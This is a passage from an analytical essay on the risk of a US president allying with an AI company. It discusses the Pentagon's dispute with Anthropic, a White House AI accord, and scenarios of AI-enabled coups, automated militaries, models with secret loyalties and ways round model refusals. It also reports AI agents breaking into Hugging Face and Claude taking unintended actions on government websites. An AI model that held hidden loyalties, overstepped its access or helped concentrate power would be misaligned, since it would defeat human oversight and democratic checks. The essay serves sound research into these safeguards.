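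Four weeks later the federal appeals court in Washington ruled the other way on a parallel designation, which Hegseth had made under a 2018 law on the security of government purchasing. The judges held, two to one, that the department had "ample support" for treating Claude as a risk. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence that they are hostile, and that he skipped the notice Congress requires (Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026)). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expected the full court to grant the petition because it had reversed rulings for the executive branch in three major cases since 2018.

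Order 4 would send soldiers to break into a rival firm, but the Anthropic dispute shows a way to hurt a rival without soldiers. Hegseth made a determination, an official issued a memo three days later, and other staff uninstalled some software. Nobody had to break down a door or detain an engineer, and an official who wondered whether this was retaliation would have found judges on both sides. The method is weaker than a raid because Anthropic kept its computers, staff and other customers. But a president could repeat it against any company that relied on government contracts.

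The timing also shows how hard it has become for the armed forces to do without these products. The war with Iran began on 28 February, two days after Anthropic's refusal. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) reports that Palantir's Maven system, which uses AI to help find and select targets, helped the military hit more than 1,000 in 24 hours. Maven was reportedly running Claude at the time. The Next Web reported in June that Amodei said a human makes the final decision on each strike. He also said he did not know what part, if any, Claude had played in a strike that killed about 120 children at a school in Minab. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault.

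If a supplier does not know how a customer uses its product, the limits in its contract depend on the customer's honesty. People who review targets at that pace also have little time to ask where a recommendation came from. A company whose tools made those recommendations could influence what officers believe they are shooting at without giving orders.

### The September accord

On 29 September 2026, seven months after Hegseth's ultimatum, Amodei signed an agreement with Trump at the White House. The other signers were the heads of Google, Meta and Nvidia, OpenAI's president, and Elon Musk, whose AI company had become part of SpaceX. According to *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026), the companies promised internal controls on their models, an independent external auditor to check them, and a board committee at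 each company to read the auditors' reports.

The accord is voluntary, though Trump called it "morally binding" and "almost like a constitution, in a way" (The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump, tech moguls, release AI deal following White House luncheon*). Its text says it may make sense to turn the steps into law over time, but on the same day Trump promised never to stifle the technology's growth. Robin Jia, a computer scientist at the University of Southern California, doubted that the country should put "so much faith in self-policing".

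A signed promise to accept auditors is very different from a plot to seize power, and the accord could make such a plot harder, since an independent auditor might notice a model with hidden loyalties. But the companies choose and pay the auditors, and the only official who could hold them to the promise is the president, who would be the company's ally in this scenario.

Trump also promised help with data centres, which face opposition from both parties in the towns where companies want to build them. He predicted that they would become "very popular" and said the companies had agreed to support local schools or reduce energy costs. This is ordinary politics, but a president who has publicly taken the companies' side would find it easier to describe protesters at a data centre as a threat to the nation's lead over China, and so to justify order 3.

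The government has also been mild about accidents. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, broke into the AI platform Hugging Face. In October Anthropic reported that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some that belonged to US government agencies. On 3 December the White House and the companies agreed on dates for carrying out the accord. One commitment is to announce by the end of the year a process for making sure models "do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways" (The Jerusalem Post, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*). The companies must also hire auditors by then, but there is no deadline for the auditors to finish (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*). California, by contrast, sued OpenAI in November over the Hugging Face break-in,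 the Los Angeles Times reported. If a president sided with a company, a state's lawyers and police might still act against it, and the two sets of armed public servants in order 3 could then face each other.

Who sits on the task force that set those dates matters more for order 1. Trump named Jay Clayton, his director of national intelligence, to lead it. Its members include Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer; the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission; and Scott Kupor, who directs the office that manages the federal workforce. The group reports to Trump and his chief of staff (Associated Press' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026)).

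Foreign spies want the companies' technology, and the companies' models can break into computers, so there are good reasons to put an intelligence chief in charge. But Clayton oversees the agencies that would report on a company's misconduct, and he now also runs the president's partnership with the companies. An analyst whose own agency head had a conflict of interest might have to send a complaint through Clayton. Nothing suggests that he would suppress it, but a future director with the same two jobs, under a president who had made a private deal with one of the signers, would have a motive and an opportunity to do so.

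The relationship can also hurt the companies. When Amodei signed the accord, Anthropic was on the Pentagon's blacklist, which the appeals court had upheld four days earlier. The president could include the company in the accord while his defense secretary kept it out of military contracts. Companies that saw this have a reason to stay on good terms with the White House, and one that wanted a president's help against its rivals would know that the government had already found legal ways to provide it.

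## Scenario studies, and forces run by AI

Every leader in the cases so far needed people to do the work, from the soldiers who cleared the way for Pullman's trains to the aides who searched desks at USAID. Researchers who write about AI and power ask what would happen if a leader needed far fewer people. They rely on estimates, arguments and fictional scenarios, which are weaker evidence than history, but they are almost the only ones who directly discuss an alliance between a head of government and an AI company.

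### An estimate of the danger

In November 2026 nonplus put the chance that fewer than 25 people will end up controlling humanity's future at about 23%. This estimate assumes that superintelligence, AI far more capable than any human, arrives this century and that engineers solve the alignment problem, so that AI systems reliably do what the people controlling them intend. If there is only a 50% chance that both assumptions hold, the estimate falls to about 12%, not counting futures in which either fails.

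The writer's ranges are wide, so the order of the routes probably deserves more attention than the percentages. The alliance is among the top two. More than half of the risk involves a head of government. Routes involving a company's leader total only about 8%, mainly because a company has to get past its own government.

A president's backing would remove that obstacle only to the extent that officials obeyed when he told them to stop doing their jobs. Any estimate for this route therefore includes a guess about obedience, so it cannot be used as evidence about obedience.

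Some ways of taking power would not involve giving an official an order, as in the fictional story of Apex AI. Rose Hadshar, a researcher at Forethought, told 80,000 Hours how power could gradually become concentrated. In her scenario, elections continue, and the candidate who offers voters the best material rewards wins. People go along because they are getting rich, while a few oligarchs decide foreign policy and investment and influence what everyone hears and believes.

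### Fewer people to persuade

Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), which Davidson wrote with Hadshar and Lukas Finnveden, explains how AI could make refusal matter less. Even a dictator relies on soldiers, civil servants and workers, who can refuse to cooperate. A leader who could replace them with AI systems openly loyal to him alone would not need their cooperation. AI systems might also be secretly loyal to someone else, such as the executive whose company trained them. A few people might also keep the most capable systems for themselves and use them to plan, persuade or hack better than anyone who opposed them.

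One fictional scenario in *AI-Enabled Coups* comes close to an alliance between a leader and an AI company. During a confrontation with a rival power, a military buys AI-controlled robots to replace soldiers. The head of state argues that the robots must obey him because he is commander in chief. Working in a hurry, the developers train the robots to follow both the law and the head of state, but never settle which comes first if the two conflict. The robots will therefore carry out some illegal orders. Nobody in the scenario has joined a plot, and an officer who objected to the purchase would seem to be arguing about a technical specification.

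Designers could easily leave legal checks out of military AI. Forethought noted in 2025 that designers built military AI only to follow instructions and relied on human operators to make sure the instructions were legal. If a later system also does the operator's job, that check will be lost unless someone builds it in.

The many-links model from the discussion of civilian control illustrates the effect. An order that needs 50 people, each with a 5% chance of refusing, succeeds about 8% of the time. If AI does the work of 45 of them, the order needs only five people and succeeds about 77% of the time. Each of the five would have to refuse 40% of the time, eight times the original rate, to bring the leader's chance back down to 8%. They would probably refuse less often than average, because a leader can choose five people much more carefully than 50.

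Automation adds less if the leader can quickly replace people who refuse. With one replacement for each, the order that needs 50 people already succeeds 88% of the time, and the order that needs five 99%. AI would therefore help a leader most in operations too fast or too secret for replacements, such as the raid in order 4.

AI could also affect people who keep their jobs. In another of Forethought's stories, most officers in a military rely on the same AI adviser because it is the best one available. Plotters hack it, and it tells all the officers at once that a coup has broad support and has already succeeded. In the earlier example of two colonels, each refuses to surround parliament only if she thinks the other is more than two-thirds likely to refuse. An adviser that both trusted could tell each that the other had agreed, and both would then obey an order they thought illegal. If the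 company that made the adviser was the president's ally, it could make the adviser do this without a hack.

The same technology gives officers a selfish reason to refuse. Forethought points out that a leader who succeeded could replace his own supporters with AI. Rulers have usually kept rewarding their generals because they still needed them. A general who understood that she was helping to make generals unnecessary would have little reason to trust a promise of wealth or promotion, so the value of obeying, W in Feaver's model, would fall. However, a leader with permanent control would protect her from later prosecution. Which of these mattered more to her would depend on what she believed about AI, and many officers may not have thought about it.

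Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) extend the argument to whole societies in *Gradual Disempowerment*. They think states, economies and cultures have reliably served people's interests only because they needed people to take part. This could change without a plot, because small improvements in AI give every organization a reason to use fewer people, and managers who resist lose out to those who don't. Forethought compares the result to countries that live off oil, whose governments tend to become less accountable because they don't depend on taxing their citizens. A president whose budget came largely from one AI company would have a similar reason to care more about the company than about the voters.

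### Offices without foot-dragging

Most of these stories involve robots or machines that outperform human experts. Rozenshtein (2025), in *The Unitary Artificial Executive*, argues that ordinary AI could already change how a president controls civilian officials. He is a law professor at the University of Minnesota who once worked on national security at the Justice Department. He thinks the practical impossibility of supervising nearly three million employees has limited presidents more than the Constitution has. Harry Truman predicted that Dwight Eisenhower, used to the army, would sit in the Oval Office giving orders and nothing would happen.

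Rozenshtein describes how AI could remove that difficulty. An agency could train a model on the president's speeches, orders and social media posts, then use it to check whether every memo matches his wishes. The model could generate a presidential opinion on matters the president had never considered. It could also scan employees' messages for signs of dissent. In early 2025, he says, DOGE used Meta's Llama 2 model to sort federal employees' replies to a mass email offering them a way to resign. Anyone can download Llama, so Meta had no way to refuse.

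For an official who planned to resist by delaying, this is worse than losing an ally. The general in Feaver's model gave up delaying once software was likely to catch her. Civilian officials risk less if they are caught, but the same software would catch more of them.

Rozenshtein thinks AI could make government faster and fairer, and he does not want to keep it out. But he asks whether the slowness, professional independence and expert disagreement that frustrate presidents also protect the country from tyranny. Foot-dragging also frustrates honest presidents with ordinary policies, as Brooks and her colleagues complained about generals. Voters might well approve of a monitoring system because it catches officials who delay a popular reform, and the same system would catch officials who delay order 2.

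Leaks would become rarer too. O'Keefe, Rozenshtein and Winter (2026), in *Executive Branch AI and the Rule of Law*, point out that the public learned of the My Lai massacre and the abuses at Abu Ghraib prison because people inside the government spoke up. Engineers will build government AI to keep secrets, so officials may give it their most controversial work. When Michael Hayden started the warrantless surveillance program in 2001, he had to gather 80 to 90 employees. If each person who knew about such a program had a 1% chance of revealing it, the chance of a leak would be about 57% with 85 people and about 5% with five.

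O'Keefe and colleagues add that AI agents could act before a court had time to intervene, and that victims of an online attack might be unable to prove that the government was behind it. Both points apply to order 4, which is meant to put a rival firm out of action. A company with much better hacking tools might do that from its own offices. The president would then need the FBI not to investigate, which is closer to order 1, and would not need to send soldiers to the rival.

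### Who commands an automated force

Armed forces would be harder to automate than offices, but automating them would have greater consequences. Cotra warns that they could come to rely on one company if a small lead can grow quickly enough. The leading AI companies have stayed within a few months of one another. But if AI begins to speed up AI research dramatically, a company a few months ahead could become so much more capable that no other company's systems could defend against its own. Cotra compares a government that uses AI loyal to its maker to one staffed by foreign double agents.

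She has in mind a company that acts without the president. If the two were allied, dependence on the company would be easier to arrange, since the president could award the contracts and describe them as a way to stay ahead of China. An alliance would also weaken the usual reaction to dependence, which is to look for a second supplier.

*Single points of failure in military AI command* (Torges, 2026) describes a military as a network that breaks large orders into small ones. An order to take an island becomes orders to steer particular ships and prepare particular landing craft. The system works because people at each level obey. It is also safer because each of them can question an order, slow it down or, if it is manifestly unlawful, refuse it, so a bad order does not spread automatically.

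Automation removes those points of resistance from the bottom up. Under an American air force program, one pilot directs several drones, which replace pilots who might have hesitated. The next step is a lead drone that is given a general objective, such as disabling the air defenses in an area, and divides the work among the others. In principle this could continue until one person commanded a fully automated force. Torges stresses that the danger grows well before then, because it depends on how few people control a decisive share of the force.

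Nuclear weapons already give a handful of people control of overwhelming force, and the states that own them have developed safeguards. Torges sorts these safeguards into three types and suggests using them for military AI.

| Safeguard | How it works | Effect on a president allied with an AI company |
|---|---|---|
| Integrity of command | Codes and secure systems ensure that forces act only on genuine orders | None, because his orders are genuine |
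| Containment | Limits on how much of the force one part can reach, and no weakness common to all of it | Restrains the company or a hacker, but he commands every part |
| Soundness of command | A second person must agree, or those below can refuse on narrow grounds such as illegality | Could stop him, if he cannot switch it off |

Commanders want integrity and containment because both protect their control. Soundness restricts commanders, who usually have to consent to it, so Torges expects them to resist. A president who was planning to misuse the force would resist hardest, but an honest one might also object that a deputy's veto could be fatal in a crisis.

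The nuclear comparison is only partly reassuring, because the United States and China have both worked hard to prevent forged and accidental launches but have left the leader largely unchecked. The Arms Control Association's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* explains that American doctrine defines nuclear command as authority that the president exercises. Nobody else can legally veto his order to launch. In China, according to AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might*, the authority belongs to one man, who chairs the Central Military Commission and leads the Communist Party. In 1974, Defense Secretary James Schlesinger, worried about Nixon's state of mind, reportedly told commanders to check with him before acting on unusual orders, but this was an improvised instruction of doubtful legal force.

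AI Frontiers argues that leaders will not let AI make nuclear decisions, because voters distrust AI and autocrats trust no one. This is probably right, but a leader who insists on making decisions himself may still be happy for machines to replace the people who carry them out.

### Machines that refuse

Several writers would have AI systems refuse unlawful orders, as soldiers must now. Forethought wants developers to train their models to follow the law and to refuse to help anyone stage a coup, get around a company's security or insert hidden loyalties into another model. Cotra would require companies to make models that obey the law instead of the company, with internal controls to stop a chief executive from secretly training them otherwise. An outside body would check that companies comply.

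Some companies have adopted such rules voluntarily. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, instructs the model not to help anyone concentrate power illegitimately, even if Anthropic itself asks, and compares this to a soldier refusing to fire on peaceful protesters. The constitution covers Anthropic's general-purpose models, but the company has said that some of its specialized models, which a government customer might be using, do not fully fit it. Written rules can also fail in practice, as they did when Claude took unintended actions on government websites in 2026.

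An AI that followed the law would have some advantages over a colonel. It would know every relevant statute, have no career to lose and not care whether its colleagues planned to refuse. But it would have the same limits as the law. Orders 1 and 2 are probably lawful, so it would carry them out. If it received order 4 with a secret opinion from the Office of Legal Counsel, it would have to decide whether to believe the government's lawyers. It would also have to decide whether to believe the story about foreign agents, which it could not investigate. Forethought asks what an AI should do in a constitutional crisis when authorities disagree about the law. Rozenshtein writes that nobody has yet worked out how to teach a model what following the law means.

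A president could also split an illegal project into harmless-looking tasks, with separate requests for a list of a firm's employees, the floor plan of its building, and a bus schedule. Forethought therefore recommends that companies keep logs and review patterns of use over many sessions, along with the role of the person who made the requests. The review would help only if the reviewers did not work for the president or his ally.

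Fifty soldiers make up to 50 decisions, but 45 copies of one model will also tend to make the same decision, so they act like a single extra link in the chain. If the model refuses nine times out of ten, and the five remaining people each refuse 5% of the time, the order succeeds in about 8% of cases, making the arrangement as good a safeguard as the original 50 people. However, a leader can reword a request to a machine as often as he likes, whereas an officer would remember being asked before and might tell someone. If each of five attempts had an independent 10% chance of getting past the model, at least one would succeed 41% of the time, and the whole order would succeed about 32% of the time.

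Using models from several companies would reduce this weakness. Forethought proposes it for military systems, and a 2026 LessWrong post mapping research on extreme power concentration suggests giving AI systems different allegiances so that they check one another. The post observes that democracies prevent coups mainly through legitimacy, professional norms and widely spread vetoes, all of which depend on anyone seizing power needing many people to cooperate. Using different suppliers might restore some of those vetoes, but Order 4 would remove them by shutting down the rival whose model was most likely to refuse.

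The most serious objection is that whoever controls a model can change it. Forethought accepts that a powerful leader could remove many of its safeguards. Employees at AI companies already use versions with few safety limits. A chief executive could demand unrestricted access to the most capable systems to increase productivity, and a president could demand it for national security. Forethought hopes that some rules would survive because a government cannot rewrite a supplier's terms of service alone. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic partly supports this, since the company refused to change its terms, though it lost military business for refusing. But a company allied with the leader would agree to the change, and the rule would not survive.

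That would leave the people who had to make the change. If existing models refused to help retrain a model to obey the president, engineers would have to do the work themselves. They could refuse more easily than the colonel, because they can resign at any time without facing a court-martial, and some could quickly find work at a competitor. Forethought judged in 2025 that inserting a secret loyalty into a prominent model without anyone noticing would be very difficult. It expected this to become easier as AI took over AI research, until an executive could have one generation of models build a hidden loyalty into the next. Auditors might detect the loyalty if they could examine the model's inner workings, training data and training code. Their chances would be worse if the company's AI was much better than theirs.

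A machine that can refuse a president also raises the question of civilian control that Hegseth put to Anthropic. A company could train its model to treat action against the company as illegal, so that a president's own systems would not help him break it up. O'Keefe and colleagues also ask how to ensure that an enemy could not exploit legal limits built into a weapon, for example by making it misidentify a legitimate target as a hospital.

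These dangers are a reason for Congress to write a short list of actions that every supplier's AI must refuse. An AI that would not act against a sitting legislature, or against a court ruling addressed to the government, would cause little trouble for an honest president but a great deal for one who gave order 5. Rozenshtein cautions that a president can veto any limit on his own power, and that Congress is too divided to override him. Congress could make the list a condition of military AI funding that the president wants, which might be easier to pass than a separate law.

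### How soon the soldiers could go

Robots have to exist in large numbers before they can replace an army. In *A Skeptical Take on AI Takeover Scenarios*, Steckler (2026) thinks many writers on AI underestimate how long that would take. The American military has more than two million troops, about 750 bases abroad, and thousands each of aircraft, missiles and tanks. People operate this equipment, guard it and mostly keep it off the internet. Steckler once commanded an army company with about $400 million worth of helicopters, drones and vehicles. He says AI agents could have disabled almost none of it, even if they controlled the whole internet and the power grid.

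Today's "AI-enabled" drones still mostly have pilots, and crews have to switch them on or load them onto catapults. The military also changes slowly. Some American cavalry units still rode horses in the 1940s, about 30 years after machine guns had made horse cavalry obsolete, and the nuclear forces used eight-inch floppy disks until 2019. Steckler accepts that a superintelligence might overcome any one of the obstacles, but thinks it unlikely to overcome all of them in time.

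Steckler is arguing against the idea that rogue AI could overthrow a government. A president who sided with a company would be in a different position, because he already commands the people who fly the army's helicopters and would not have to seize them. Steckler's facts still imply that for some years any large use of force would need crews, mechanics and guards, so the president would depend on their willingness. Steckler also considers a route closer to this scenario, in which AI threatens or persuades leaders into ordering their forces to stand down, and subordinates might comply. An allied president would give that order without being threatened, and most units would find it easy to obey because they would just have to stay in barracks.

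A coup may not require control of the whole military. Forethought notes that coups have succeeded with a few battalions when the plotters kept other forces from intervening. Three battalions might have 2,400 soldiers, about 0.1% of the troops in Steckler's count. A president could put the first autonomous systems in one new unit near Washington before the rest of the army had finished replacing its trucks.

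Software also spreads faster than vehicles. Rozenshtein cites a Pentagon program, Project Maven, in which 20 people using AI did work that had needed 2,000 people. Analysts, planners and clerks are therefore likely to lose their part in carrying out orders well before infantry do. The division of labor in the five test orders would change roughly as follows.

| Order | People it needs now | What software could take over | What would need robots |
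|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Stop reporting on the company | A director and a few analysts | Most of the analysts' work | Nothing |
| 2. Give its staff classified access | Security officers and system administrators | Background checks and user accounts | Nothing |
| 3. Guard its data centres | Hundreds of soldiers | Watching cameras, planning patrols | Holding the fence against state police |
| 4. Seize a rival and hold its staff | Hundreds of soldiers, and their lawyers | Finding the staff, breaking into the computers | Entering buildings and detaining people |
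| 5. Defy a court and stop Congress meeting | Officials who ignore the ruling, troops for a cordon | Legal arguments, messages to the troops | The cordon |

A seizure of power in the next few years would thus still need hundreds of people for its most visible parts, and the evidence from Seoul, Lima and Washington is relevant to how they would behave. The quiet parts are already easier to automate, and they involve the orders that the law gives officials the least reason to refuse. Surveys of soldiers would have little relevance to a seizure that happened after armies had become largely automated, because few soldiers would take part in it.

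Nobody can say with confidence when the change will happen. Steckler's examples suggest it will take decades, but they come from a time when people did all the engineering. If Cotra is right that AI could suddenly speed up its own development, weapons and factories might then change faster than the floppy disks did. Torges also expects a country to feel forced to automate once its enemies have done so.

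An American president normally has at most eight years in office, so one who sided with a company today might have to act while he still needed soldiers. The company, which has no term limit, could sell systems to the armed forces during one president's term and wait for a later president willing to use them. The officials who write the specifications, test the systems and approve the purchases would be best placed to prevent this, although none of them would have received an order to help anyone seize power.
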